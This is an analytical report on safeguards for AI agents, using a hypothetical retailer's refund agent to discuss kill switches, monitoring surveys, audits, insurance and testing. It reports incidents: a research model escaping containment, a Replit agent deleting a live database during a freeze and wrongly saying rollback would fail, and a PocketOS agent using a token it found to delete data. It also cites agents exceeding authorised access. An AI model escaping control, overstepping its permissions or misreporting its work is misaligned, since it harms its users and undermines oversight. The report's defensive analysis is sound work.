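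Revoking a token may not work immediately either. Some systems accept a token until it expires, without checking whether anyone has revoked it. With a 15-minute token, the refund agent could send about 20 more refunds after the retailer revoked it, which is another reason to pause the queue first.

Stopping an agent halfway through a task can create new errors. Suppose a retailer's agent is stopped after it sends a refund but before it marks the order as refunded. When someone restarts the agent, it may pay the refund again. The retailer can prevent this by giving each refund a unique number and having the payment system reject any number it has already processed.

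The retailer can reverse some effects completely. It can correct an order record, withdraw a claim against the courier, or cancel a refund that is still in a one-hour hold. If it has a backup that the agent couldn't reach, it can restore deleted data. But it can't take back a sent email or undo the leak of an address. It can ask customers to return money, although the staff time and lost goodwill from chasing 1,000 people for $20 each might outweigh the money recovered.

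Someone also needs the authority to start these steps. Raghu Nandakumara of Illumio told Zorz that the business leader who approved an agent should be responsible for its results, while the head of security should be responsible for how quickly the company can stop it. Both may be unreachable at night or on weekends. The employee on duty should therefore be able to pause refunds without asking them, because a needless pause does much less harm than a long delay in stopping the agent.

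### Response time and the agent's speed

The harm an agent does before it stops depends on its speed and on three delays:

harm = actions per minute × (minutes to detect + minutes to decide + minutes to stop) × average loss per action

Stopping a running agent can take hours. On 20 September 2026, an internal OpenAI research model escaped from a restricted training environment through a gap in the filter that controlled which internet addresses it could look up. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the company's kill switch failed. Stan's *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (2026) reports that the agent ran for 2.5 hours before OpenAI stopped it.

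In November, OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, a statement on its safeguards, and described a much faster way to stop its research models. OpenAI's *Control Room* explains that a central system halts a job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause the job. If the central system fails, model output also stops.

The improvement is real but smaller than comparing 35 seconds with 2.5 hours suggests. The 35 seconds don't include the time it takes a person or an automated system to notice a problem and decide to stop the job. The system covers OpenAI's research work, and a company that uses an OpenAI model in its own agent doesn't automatically get the same stop button. Stopping a model's output doesn't undo its earlier commands, and a program the agent started elsewhere may keep running.

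OpenAI stops training automatically, without waiting for a human decision, if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet, according to a Japanese news report (日本時事新聞, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内*, 2026). An automatic stop makes sense here because these models should never be online during training, so there are few legitimate exceptions.

The table applies different response times to the refund agent. The thief has its token and sends a $200 refund every second, starting with $2 million in the payment account and none of the day's cap used:

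| Total time to stop | Refunds at the agent's normal pace | Lost to the thief without a daily cap | Lost to the thief with an $80,000 cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 seconds | At most 1 | $7,000 | $7,000 |
| 14 minutes | 19 | $168,000 | $80,000 |
| 2.5 hours | 208 | $1.8 million | $80,000 |
| 24 hours | 2,000 | $2 million | $80,000 |

The thief would reach the $80,000 cap in less than seven minutes. A person who has to wake up, read an alert and log in will probably take longer, so in an attack this fast, only an automatic stop is likely to keep the loss below the cap.

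People have much more time to intervene when the agent makes mistakes at its normal pace. Even if every refund were wrong, stopping the agent after 14 minutes would limit the loss to about 19 payments, or roughly $500 at the average refund amount. The retailer can handle such mistakes without a 35-second stop, provided someone answers alerts at weekends.

### How many organisations can do this?

In February 2026, IT Brief UK reported that 47% of AI agents at surveyed organisations were "not actively monitored or secured", the best-known figure on unmonitored agents. The polling firm Opinion Matters ran the survey for Gravitee, which sells software for managing connections between programs and AI agents. The respondents were 750 senior technology staff, 500 in the United States and 250 in the United Kingdom, at organisations with more than 250 employees.

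The 47% is a share of agents, not of companies, and respondents must have estimated it even though they may not know about every agent. The wording also combines monitoring with security. If the retailer logged every refund its agent made but nobody read the log, one respondent might count the agent as monitored and another might not. Gravitee benefits from a high number. Large companies were still plausibly leaving many agents unwatched, but the survey can't show whether the true share was closer to a third or two-thirds.

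Agents and other programs exchange requests through application programming interfaces (APIs). Salt Security, which sells API protection, surveyed more than 300 security leaders for its report *The State of AI and API Security*. *Some thoughts on Salt Security’s State of AI and API security report* (2026), an outside analysis by Osterman Research, highlights that 92% of organisations lacked advanced security capabilities for agents and only 24% had a fully automated inventory of their APIs.

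"Advanced" is a demanding standard, so organisations in the 92% may still have some protection. The inventory figure is more useful, because a company can't watch what its agent does through a connection it has forgotten. A small retailer with four connections could keep track of them by hand, but a company with thousands probably couldn't. Osterman Research says that seeing what agents do would help a lot but is only the first step.

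Zorz reports that in Illumio's survey, 84% of respondents said their companies could see how AI systems accessed data and other systems, but only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent took. The retailer would need something closer to the second ability to find every wrongly refunded toaster.

Responses to failures also seem slow. A Cloud Security Alliance survey, paid for by the agent-security company Zenity, found that detecting and responding to incidents with agents took hours or even days. Those times depend partly on how well companies monitor their agents, because incidents they don't notice aren't counted. But even a few hours would be too slow to limit a fast theft from the retailer's payment account.

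## Can self-reports show that safeguards work?

Nearly all the survey figures on permissions, approvals and monitoring are self-reported by organisations. Staff at the online retailer could say reliably whether refunds above $200 need approval. They would be less sure whether someone actually reviews each request, and they could only guess how much money the rule saves.

### Three claims about one safeguard

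| Claim | What it means for the $200 rule | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The safeguard exists | The retailer has adopted the rule | The written policy, or the setting in the payment system |
| It operates as intended | Every refund above $200 waits until an employee has looked at it | Payment records and trial refunds |
| It reduces harm | The retailer loses less to wrong refunds than it would without the rule | A comparison with similar refunds that the rule doesn't cover |

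A rule can exist without operating as intended, and even one that operates as intended may not prevent losses. For example, a rule might require an employee to review large refunds. If the agent splits a $300 refund into two payments of $150 and neither is reviewed, the rule isn't operating as intended. If the employee reviews every large refund but never spots an error, the rule is operating but prevents no losses.

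Surveys mostly ask whether organisations have safeguards. Christopher Steffen, who wrote the EMA report on agents, told Mascellino that most organisations have policies and that the gap is "between what's written down and what's enforced".

In the latest survey by the AI Index and McKinsey, 44% of respondents considered autonomous or unintended actions by AI a relevant risk, and 29% said their organisation was actively mitigating it, according to Stanford HAI. It is unclear from that answer what the organisation does, because "actively mitigating" could mean weekly tests of the agent or a committee discussion twice a year.

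In early 2025, Accenture and Stanford researchers surveyed 1,500 organisations with annual revenue of at least $500 million. They scored organisational measures, such as support from the chief executive, separately from operational ones, such as testing systems against attacks. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) reports that the organisational scores rose notably in a year, while the operational ones lagged behind. Both scores rest on the companies' own answers, but the result suggests that a survey about policies alone would overstate progress.

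For the third claim, surveys offer incident rates, leaders' confidence, and the benefits that respondents credit to their own policies.

### Why incident rates run from 8% to 95%

At the top of the range, Infosys' *Responsible Enterprise AI in the Agentic Era* reports that 95% of executives had seen "negative consequences" from their company's use of AI. The Cloud Security Alliance has published two rates for agents alone, one of them in Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026), from the survey that Zenity paid for. The definitions differ enormously:

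| Survey | Share reporting | What counted | Period | Who answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Index and McKinsey, from Stanford HAI | 8% | Harm from any AI to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment | Past year | About 500 organisations |
| Cloud Security Alliance, for Zenity | 47% | A security incident involving an agent | Past year | 445 IT and security professionals |
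| Cloud Security Alliance, for Token Security | 65% | An agent-related incident | Past 12 months | 418 IT and security professionals |
| EMA, from TechInformed | 65% | An agent acting outside its intended scope or authorised access, including near misses | Not stated | 202 technology and security leaders |
| Infosys | 95% | Negative consequences, including inaccurate predictions | Past two years | 1,500 senior executives |

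Near misses account for more than half of the 57-point gap between EMA's 65% and the AI Index's 8%. TechInformed reports that 36% of EMA's respondents had caught the agent before it did material harm, and 29% had suffered a measurable impact. If the refund agent tried to open a payroll file and the system blocked it, the retailer could answer yes to EMA and no to the AI Index.

The remaining 29% is still more than three times 8%. EMA's examples of impact included damage to reputation and operations, which the AI Index's definition might not cover. EMA also surveyed only organisations deploying or evaluating agents, and 91% of its respondents worked in technology. The AI Index and McKinsey surveyed people responsible for AI governance, risk or investment, who may never hear about faults that engineers fix quickly.

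The AI Index's figure covers every kind of AI, while EMA's covers only agents, so if nothing else had differed, the AI Index's figure would have been at least as high as EMA's.

The time period probably matters least. In the Accenture and Stanford survey, 56% reported an attack on their AI over two years, and 51% reported unintended decisions by it. Stanford HAI published those figures in the same chapter as the AI Index's first 8% figure, which came from a 2024 survey of 759 people. If 8% of organisations have an incident each year, at most 16% can have had one in two years, so doubling the period explains at most eight of the 48 points between 8% and 56%.

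Definitions don't fully explain the difference between the surveys. According to Cloud Security Alliance, every respondent who reported an incident in the survey for Token Security said it had a material business impact. If respondents understood the question, 65% of these organisations had suffered real harm from an agent in a year, compared with EMA's 29%. The two samples may have differed a lot, or respondents may have called almost anything "material".

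The Cloud Security Alliance's two rates are 18 points apart, although both surveys asked IT and security professionals about a one-year period and were conducted within a few months of each other. Chance would explain a gap of about 7 points. The word "security" in one definition may have excluded ordinary mistakes such as a wrong refund. But Infosecurity Magazine's *Unchecked AI Agents Cause Cybersecurity Incidents at Two Thirds of Firms* also describes the incidents behind the 65% rate as cybersecurity incidents, so this explanation is uncertain.

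Survey sponsors also sometimes overstate their results. Zenity's survey found that 53% of organisations had seen agents exceed their permissions and that 8% said agents never did. In the press release, Zenity's chief executive, Ben Kliger, called these violations "routine for 9 in 10 organizations". His figure counts everyone who didn't answer "never", including anyone who didn't know, as having a routine problem.

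None of these rates shows whether safeguards help, because none comes from comparing organisations that have a safeguard with similar ones that don't. The lower figures are a better starting point for estimating how often agents cause serious harm, and EMA's for estimating how often agents exceed their limits.

### The safer-looking firm may be the worse one

Organisations can report only the incidents they notice:

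reported incidents = actual incidents × share detected

| Firm | Actual incidents | Share detected | Reported incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm A | 10 | 90% | 9 |
| Firm B | 30 | 20% | 6 |
| Firm B after improving its safeguards and monitoring | 15 | 80% | 12 |

Firm B has three times as many incidents as Firm A but reports a third fewer. When Firm B introduces new safeguards, its actual incidents halve but its reported incidents double. Anyone judging by self-reports would conclude that the safeguards had made incidents more common.

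A firm could calculate the true number of incidents by dividing the number reported by the share detected, but it can't learn that share from the incidents it already knows about. Somebody has to look for missed incidents, for instance by checking a random sample of refunds.

Most surveys also ask only whether an organisation had any incident. As in testing before launch, a small chance of detecting each incident adds up over many incidents. Firm B has a 99.9% chance of noticing at least one of its 30 incidents, so both firms would answer yes and look identical. A firm with a single incident and 20% detection has a 20% chance of noticing it. If every company in a survey were like that, four out of five would truthfully say they knew of no incident.

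Nobody has published a good estimate of the share that real organisations detect, but many admit to blind spots. In the Cloud Security Alliance's survey for Zenity, 16% of respondents were highly confident that they could detect threats specific to agents, and 44% had low or no confidence. Osterman Research's *The State of AI 2026* (2026), a survey commissioned by the software company AvePoint, found that 21.1% of organisations could not account for unsanctioned agent activity. Seven of EMA's 202 respondents usually learned first from a customer or partner that an agent had gone out of scope.

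Even when an organisation notices harm, it may not realise that an agent caused it. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, 68% of organisations could not clearly distinguish agents' activity from people's. Such confusion is especially likely when an agent uses an employee's account.

Surprisingly, only 5% of respondents to the AI Index survey said they didn't know whether they had had an incident, and 87% said they had not. Many of the 87% probably meant that they hadn't heard of one.

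Imperfect detection distorts counts of small errors more than counts of disasters. A retailer might never notice a thousand mistaken refunds of $20, but it would notice an empty payment account even with poor monitoring.

### Confidence as evidence

In the third quarter of 2026, 73% of leaders told KPMG they were confident in their existing ability to manage AI risks at scale, up from 57% a quarter earlier. If each survey sampled roughly 200 leaders, chance could explain a change of about 9 points, so the 16-point rise is probably not due to chance alone.

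It is less clear that safeguards improved. KPMG links the growing confidence to cost reviews, usage budgets and monitoring dashboards, which mostly control spending. The share of leaders reporting bans on autonomous decisions in high-risk cases was only slightly higher than in early 2026. The share of organisations with multi-agent systems jumped from 6% to 25% in the same quarter, after two quarters without change. Companies rarely build such systems that fast, so KPMG may again have surveyed a different mix of leaders.

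The AI Index survey seems to point the other way. It asked organisations that had had an AI incident to rate their own response. These are the shares Stanford HAI reports:

| Rating of own response | 2024 survey | 2025 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 28% | 18% |
| Good | 39% | 24% |
| Satisfactory | 19% | 32% |
| Needs improvement | 13% | 21% |
| Insufficient | 2% | 5% |

Only 8% of organisations had an incident to rate, about 60 in the first survey and 40 in the second. The 10-point fall in "excellent" ratings is a change from about 17 organisations to about seven, which could easily be chance in groups this small. The combined share for "excellent" and "good" fell from 67% to 42%, which is less likely to be chance.

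McKinsey reports that almost 60% had "satisfactory or negative views" of their response, which makes the results sound worse than they are. Most of that group chose "satisfactory", and only 26% gave a negative rating.

Both trends can be real. In 2026, KPMG asked leaders of large American companies about their capabilities, whereas the AI Index and McKinsey asked organisations around the world, mostly before 2026, how they had handled an actual incident. Answers about incidents are better evidence because the respondents have seen their safeguards tested. Even so, a lower rating could mean that responses got worse, that incidents got harder to handle, or that people now expect more of themselves.

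Confidence would be useful evidence if confident organisations had fewer problems. Two surveys allow a rough check. In EMA's survey, 92% were confident in their governance frameworks, according to Cequence Security, and 65% had seen an agent act out of scope, so at least 57% of respondents were confident and had seen this happen. In the survey for Token Security, 68% were highly confident that they could see their agents and 82% had discovered an agent they didn't know about, so at least half the respondents were highly confident and had made such a discovery.

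Some of that confidence may be reasonable, since a company that catches an out-of-scope action before it does harm has some grounds for trusting its framework. A company's strong confidence that it can see every agent is much harder to defend after it unexpectedly finds one it didn't know about.

Organisations' overconfidence also predates AI agents. In 2021, BCG found that 55% of organisations overestimated how developed their responsible-AI programmes were, according to BizTechReports' *Many Large Organizations Are Overestimating Their Responsible AI Maturity*.

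### Does spending on responsible AI pay off?

McKinsey found that organisations investing at least $25 million in responsible AI were far more likely to credit AI with over 5% of their operating profit. It concludes that such investment is "a key enabler of sustained value creation", but a correlation alone does not establish that the investment created the value.

Company size is one alternative explanation. Among organisations with annual revenue of at least $30 billion, 41% expected to spend $25 million or more, while most of those below $1 billion expected to spend less than $5 million. The big spenders are therefore mostly very large companies, which also have more data and engineers and larger compliance departments.

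Profit could also lead to spending on safeguards, since a company that earns a lot from AI can afford more of them and has more AI to protect. The timing makes this more plausible, because the question was about investment over the coming year, which can't have caused this year's profit. Companies that plan to spend heavily have probably done so before, so past investment may still have contributed to profit, but the published survey results can't show whether it did.

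The same problem affects McKinsey's wider survey. Tinkoff and colleagues found that 92 "high performers", which attributed at least 5% of operating profit and significant value to AI, were much more likely than others to be working to prevent unauthorised or unintended actions. They were also more than three times as likely to be scaling agents in most business functions, which gives them more reason to guard against such actions.

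None of these comparisons measures harm. A retailer could earn more from its refund agent and still send more money to the wrong people.

Infosys' *Responsible AI (RAI) is not just desirable, but essential* does address harm, stating that good practice "leads to a 39% drop in incident costs". But only 2% of the companies, about 30 out of 1,500, met its full standard, and firms that excel at everything on a long checklist probably differ from the rest in many other ways. The finding therefore links good practice to lower incident costs but doesn't show that one causes the other.

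### Do policies reduce incidents?

In the AI Index survey, 25% of respondents said that responsible-AI policies had reduced the number of incidents at their organisation, up from 17% a year earlier. Part of the rise comes from more organisations having a policy. Excluding organisations without one, the share was 22% in the first survey, as Stanford HAI reported at the time, and would be about 28% in the second by the same method. This 6-point rise is barely more than chance would produce.

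The 25% reporting a decrease is also hard to reconcile with the incident rate. An organisation can reduce its incidents only if it had some, and only 8% reported any in each year. At least two-thirds of those reporting a decrease must have used a looser definition of an incident, compared with a more distant past, or credited the policy with preventing incidents that never happened. A good policy should prevent incidents, but respondents cannot observe the ones it prevented.

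The respondents were also judging their own work, and people who wrote a policy are unlikely to say that it achieved nothing. The published answers didn't include an increase in incidents, although better reporting under a new policy could easily raise the number recorded.

These answers can change meaning when another report repeats them. McKinsey's *Insights on responsible AI from the Global AI Trust Maturity Survey* presents the 22% as a benefit reported by companies that had already invested in responsible AI. The AI Index presents the same 22% as the effect of having policies. The difference matters to anyone setting a budget, because a company can write a policy for almost nothing.

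PwC (2025) asked 310 American business leaders what they "think" are the biggest benefits organisations can gain from responsible AI, a question that a leader whose company had no safeguards could have answered. The chart's title nevertheless describes their answers as business outcomes that responsible AI enabled.

Policies may well reduce incidents, especially where software enforces them. But the main reason to think so is how the policies work, and the survey answers add very little evidence.

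### What self-reports are good for

Surveys take less work than inspections and can cover more organisations. EMA could ask 202 organisations about a dozen safeguards in one questionnaire, while inspecting the agents at even ten of them would take specialists weeks and require each organisation's consent.

Self-reports also cover things that leave no public record, such as near misses. A company that stops an agent in time has no reason to announce it, so without surveys like EMA's, outsiders would know almost nothing about how common near misses are.

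Self-reports can also show what organisations intend to do. In the Accenture and Stanford survey, 64% of organisations leaned towards putting safety before innovation and 58% were exploring agents with minimal supervision, so at least 22% were doing both. An inspection of running systems would miss this, because many of those agents did not exist yet.

Self-reports are most believable when respondents admit a weakness. Most respondents want their employer to look competent, and a security chief who says the company lacks a basic safeguard is usually admitting a failure in their own department. In EMA's survey, 46% of respondents said they could not easily produce a complete record of what a given agent had done over the previous 30 days. The true share is probably at least that high, since some of the others may never have tried.

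Claims of strength can also be useful as an upper limit. Only 32% of EMA's respondents said they could automatically detect and contain an out-of-scope action within minutes. If people exaggerate, the real share is lower, and either way most of these organisations don't have a safeguard that could stop a fast theft.

Admissions of weakness have their own bias, even apart from the sponsors' interest in bad news, because a security team that wants a bigger budget has a reason to describe its defences as poor. Specific admissions are therefore more reliable than general ones. A manager could check the claim "we cannot produce last month's record for this agent" in an afternoon, while "we are not prepared for AI risks" reflects how respondents feel as much as the actual state of their defences.

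## What other evidence shows whether safeguards work?

Self-reports can show which safeguards companies have, but rarely whether those safeguards prevent harm. Incidents, deliberate tests, audits and insurance claims can provide some of that missing evidence. Tests probably provide the most useful evidence, and the online retailer could run them on its own refund agent within a few weeks.

### Two deleted databases

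In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an app with a coding agent from the company Replit. The agent deleted the app's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025). *Bounded Loops* describes this deletion, which happened during an unenforced freeze.

SaaStr counts eleven warnings in capital letters telling the agent not to change anything. Those warnings were almost the only thing protecting the data, because Replit used the same database for testing and live use, which SaaStr hadn't realised.

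Replit's rollback feature, which restores an earlier version of a project, limited the damage. The agent told Lemkin that a rollback wouldn't work, but he recovered the data anyway. Another customer might have believed the agent and given up on records that still existed.

Replit then began separating test and live databases automatically. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, told users this would prevent such deletions "categorically", The Stack reported. Replit also improved rollbacks and worked on a mode that lets the agent plan changes without making them. SaaStr welcomed these changes but doubted that the planning mode would enforce a freeze. Separate databases are a strong fix for an agent that builds software, but they would help the refund agent much less because it has to work with live orders.

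In April 2026, an agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. Railway hosted the database, and Abdelwahab gives the company's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The agent was working on an unrelated problem when it found an access token on the user's computer and used it to delete the data.

The Daily WTF's *Empty Pockets* quotes PocketOS's founder as saying that the company had created that token only to manage web addresses and did not know it could delete anything. Railway offered narrower tokens, but Abdelwahab concedes that the easiest way to create a token gave it more access than the work required.

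Railway had a safeguard for this kind of mistake. Anyone who deleted a database through its dashboard had 48 hours to undo it. But deletions requested by a program took effect immediately, and the agent deleted the database that way. The customer's backups also seemed to disappear with the database. Railway keeps separate off-site copies for disasters, and it recovered all the data.

Railway now delays every deletion by 48 hours, however it is requested. Abdelwahab concludes that the problem can't recur, which is a little too confident. If an agent deleted a rarely used database at six on Friday evening, the 48 hours would run out on Sunday, before anyone was back at work.

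### Excess access at Amazon and a missing check at Meta

The facts are less settled about a December 2025 interruption at AWS, Amazon's cloud business. The Financial Times reported that engineers let the company's coding agent, Kiro, make certain changes. According to Reuters' summary of that report, the agent chose to delete and recreate the environment it was working on, and the interruption lasted 13 hours.

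Amazon instead blames "user error", saying that someone had misconfigured a role (a set of permissions). It says the event affected only a tool for tracking cloud costs, in one of 39 regions, and denies the newspaper's claim of a second event.

On either account, the agent may have had too much access. Amazon told The Stack that the engineer's role had broader permissions than expected. An AWS spokesperson said that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but that users can configure which actions it may take (TechRadar, *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*). The Decoder reports that the engineers didn't need a second person's approval, which AWS would normally require. AWS has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems and added staff training.

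Amazon is right that a person with the same role could have caused the same outage, but excess permissions may be more dangerous when an agent has them, because an engineer would probably hesitate before deleting a whole environment to fix a fault. The damage stayed small mainly because the agent was working on a minor service in a single region.

Attackers caused the fourth failure. Meta had an AI support tool that helped locked-out Instagram users reset their passwords. If someone gave it an email address that didn't belong to the account, the system sent the reset link there anyway. Krebs on Security (2026) reported that instructions spread on the messaging service Telegram and that intruders briefly defaced the Obama White House's account.

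In its *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, Meta maintains that the AI tool worked as intended and blames a bug in separate code that should have compared the address with the one on file. If so, Meta had rightly put the check outside the model, but the check failed. Dayos, the Singapore software company, classed the same task, password resets, as fully reversible and let its agent handle it alone.

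Two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, protected users who had switched it on, because an intruder could not log in with the new password alone. Meta disabled the tool and cancelled the outstanding links on the day it discovered the problem. It had fixed the bug by 12 June, according to the *Notice of security incident* (2026) it sent to users.

Meta responded quickly once it discovered the breach, but discovery took 44 days. The Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) list 17 April as the start of the breach and 31 May as the date of discovery, with 20,225 people affected. Meta told Nebraska that its count for the state was an upper bound because some of the logins may have been legitimate, and the same probably applies to the total. An alert for reset links going to unfamiliar addresses could have helped most of these people, while a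 better off switch would have helped hardly any.

### Why incidents can't give a failure rate

These four cases are good evidence of how safeguards fail. A single deletion is enough to show that written instructions don't reliably stop an agent, and that a safeguard on one route does little if another route lacks it. The cases also suggest that recovery deserves more attention than it gets in surveys. SaaStr and PocketOS both lost a live database and got it back. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes a case in which an agent with access to a production server wiped a finished season, and the show couldn't air.

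Incidents don't show how often a safeguard fails, because the times it works are rarely reported. If Railway's 48-hour delay had saved a hundred other customers, few people outside those companies would have heard about it.

Counting incidents can make the better safeguard look worse. Suppose 10,000 agents work under a software block that stops 99% of forbidden deletions, and 100 agents work under a written instruction that stops 50%. If each agent attempts one forbidden deletion, the block fails 100 times and the instruction fails 50 times. Someone who counted news reports would conclude that the block fails twice as often, although it is 50 times less likely to fail on each attempt.

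Larger collections have the same problem. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* gathers 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker, which is useful for deciding what to test. However, nobody knows how many tasks agents performed in total, so the collection can't show how often they cause damage.

Incidents also become public for reasons largely unrelated to how common they are. Lemkin has a large audience and posted about the deletion as it happened. Meta had to notify state authorities. A retailer that overpaid 1,000 customers by $20 would have no obvious reason to tell anyone. Some organisations don't know about their own incidents. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed three cases in which its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' live systems. One of the cases had gone undetected for months.

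Reid and colleagues note that there is often no consensus even on how to measure a single agent's failure rate. The organisation that runs the agent is in the best position to measure it, because it can count attempts as well as failures.

### Testing people with planted errors

An organisation can test human review by adding errors on purpose and counting how many the reviewers catch. The retailer could insert 100 wrong refunds into its approval queue, such as a toaster refund for a customer who complained about a kettle. The payment system would block the planted refunds, so the retailer would lose no money if a reviewer approved one.

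If reviewers catch 80 of the 100, their estimated catch rate is 80%, with a 95% range of roughly 71% to 87%. That is precise enough for most decisions, and easily enough to distinguish a good review process from one like the permission prompts in Anthropic's experiment, where people refused about 14% of dangerous commands.

The result also gives the share of incidents detected, which self-reports can't. If the same reviewers found 40 real errors over the same period, the actual number would be about 40 ÷ 0.8 = 50, so they probably missed around ten. Using the ends of the range instead gives 46 to 56 real errors.

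Testing reviewers with planted errors works only if those errors resemble real ones. In the coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, people fixed some hidden faults far more often than others. A retailer that planted only obvious mix-ups could measure an 80% catch rate even if its reviewers missed nearly every case where the agent misread the refund policy. The best source of planted errors is past mistakes that customers or accountants found, with the names and amounts changed, though these leave out the kinds of error that nobody has noticed.

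The planted errors should also be rare. A reviewer who handles the 100 largest refunds sees only about one real error a day. Planting ten more a day would make errors so common that the reviewer would stay unusually alert. Planting two a day would affect the reviewer's alertness less, but the test would take ten working weeks. The retailer should tell staff that it sometimes plants errors, but not when. Otherwise they may reasonably feel that their employer is trying to trick them.

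### Testing an agent that hasn't failed yet

A clean test record still leaves room for failures. If an agent fails in a share p of cases, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3 ÷ n

| Clean runs, with no failures | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Wrong refunds a day at that rate |
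|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | About 60 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 6 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | Fewer than 1 |

The true rate may well be far lower than the bound, but 1,000 clean runs aren't enough for the retailer to rule out six wrong refunds a day.

The formula assumes that the runs are independent, but runs in a test suite often aren't. Suppose the 1,000 runs consist of 50 complaints, each repeated 20 times. If failure depends mostly on the type of complaint, the retailer has effectively tested only 50 cases, and the bound is about 6%. Repeating each complaint shows whether the agent gives consistent results, but it's a poor substitute for testing a wider range of complaints.

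The tester should also count a skipped procedure as a failure even when the outcome is right, as *CXBench* did.

The formula's assumptions don't hold for attackers, who choose their messages to cause failures and can keep trying. Even if each malicious message had a 0.3% chance of success, someone who sent 1,000 different ones would have about a 95% chance of getting at least one through. A low failure rate on ordinary complaints is therefore weak evidence that an agent can resist prompt injection.

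Fixed software limits need far fewer trials, because a payment system that rejects one $201 refund will reject the next one too, until somebody changes the settings. Testers instead need to try every route around the limit, such as splitting a $300 refund into two payments, requesting it through a different tool, or using a token that the retailer cancelled last week. If PocketOS or Railway had tested only the dashboard, the 48-hour delay would have passed. One trial deletion through the programming interface, on a database that nobody needed, would have shown that the delay didn't apply there.

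The retailer can test its recovery in the same way, by restoring last night's backup to a spare server and switching off the agent without warning on a Saturday, and timing both. These drills do less harm than discovering a weakness during a real theft. They should also test detection, because a drill that began with a manager announcing the problem would have missed the 44 days that mattered at Meta.

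### What audits and certificates inspect

A customer choosing a supplier can't run most of these tests, so it may rely on an outside inspector. The value of that depends on what the inspector looks at:

| Check | What the inspector examines | Does it test performance? |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | Policies, risk assessments, responsibilities and records of internal reviews | Mostly no |
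| SOC 2 Type 2 report | Whether security controls operated over a period of months | It tests operation, but not the effect on harm |
| AIUC-1 certificate | Policies, along with technical tests of the agent | Partly |
| AI Agent Index | What developers publish about their agents | No |

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard, published in 2023, for how an organisation manages AI. To certify an organisation, auditors read documents, interview staff and look for evidence that it follows its own procedures. The certificate covers this management system rather than any particular agent, so the retailer could be certified even if its agent refunded the wrong orders, provided the company had a process for finding and correcting such errors. The audit might still help, since it should reveal that an agent has no owner or that nobody has planned for an incident.

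Many software suppliers also give customers a SOC 2 report, in which an accountant assesses the supplier's security controls. A Type 1 report covers only the design of the controls on a given date. For a Type 2 report, the accountant also checks whether the controls operated, perhaps by picking 40 large refunds at random and looking for an approval on each. That check would reveal that staff routinely skipped the approval step, but not that a reviewer approved everything, because all 40 approvals would be on file.

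AIUC-1, a newer standard written for agents, was launched in 2025 by a start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company. It combines a review of policies with repeated technical tests, which is closer to what a deployer needs. But the company also helps arrange insurance for agents, so it has an interest in businesses trusting its certificates. A pass is also less informative than the number of attacks tried and the number that worked. A tester's report should describe the method too, because Saeri and colleagues found that people use "red teaming", the usual term for simulated attacks, for quite different activities by different parties.

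Developers publish surprisingly little of this information. A team led by the University of Cambridge examined 30 prominent agents as of 31 December 2025, including Microsoft Copilot Studio and Claude Code. AI Agent Index's *Further Details* has these results:

| Disclosure | Number of agents |
|---|---|
| No internal safety results published | 25 of 30 |
| No information on testing by outsiders | 23 of 30 |
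| Safety evaluations of the agent published, among the most autonomous | 4 of 13 |

The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* quotes a description of safety disclosure as "dangerously lagging". That seems fair for what developers publish, but the index can't show how well the agents perform, because the researchers read public documents and tried some demonstrations but ran no experiments. A developer that tests thoroughly and publishes nothing would look the same in the index as one that never tests.

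The companies had four weeks to correct their entries in the index, and only four sent substantive comments. A large customer can ask for test results under a confidentiality agreement, and a supplier's refusal would be informative. For a small retailer, though, the index suggests that the claim "we use a trusted provider" often rests on very little evidence the retailer could check.

The index also found that responsibility is split, because most agents combine one company's model with another's software. At PocketOS, the danger came from combining an agent from one company, a token from another and a computer belonging to a third.

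### What insurers know

Insurers should eventually have some of the best evidence, because they pay when safeguards fail. PYMNTS's *AI CEOs Could Be Held Liable For Rogue Model Actions* (2026) reports that insurers expect multimillion-dollar claims over agents that act outside their instructions. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) describes courts, regulators and insurers leaving businesses to pay for their chatbots' errors.

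Some insurers are limiting their exposure. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to add standard clauses, drafted by the data company Verisk, that exclude harm caused by generative AI from general liability policies. Those policies mainly cover injury, damaged property and certain offences such as defamation, so they were never likely to cover mistaken refunds. Losses from a stolen token would more naturally fall under cyber or crime insurance, where the wording may not mention agents. A deployer should ask its insurer in writing whether its policies cover mistakes by an authorised agent.

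Cyber insurers typically ask applicants about login security, backups and plans for responding to incidents. They have no settled list of questions about agents. They could sensibly ask whether each agent has its own identity, what it can spend or delete without approval, and when the company last tested the agent's off switch. There also appear to be no public claims data linking such answers to losses.

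Cyber insurance shows how those data could reveal differences between safeguards that a survey of executives' opinions would probably miss. In 2023, the insurance broker Marsh McLennan matched companies' answers to a security questionnaire with their later claims. Companies that applied secure standard settings across their systems were nearly six times less likely to have had an incident than those that didn't. Multi-factor login, which insurers have long favoured, was associated with a much smaller reduction in risk, and only when companies used it everywhere.

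Some of the sixfold difference probably comes from careful companies' other habits. But insurance claims measure outcomes much better than confidence does. The answers are also more reliable than those in an ordinary survey, because an insurer may refuse to pay if an answer is false.

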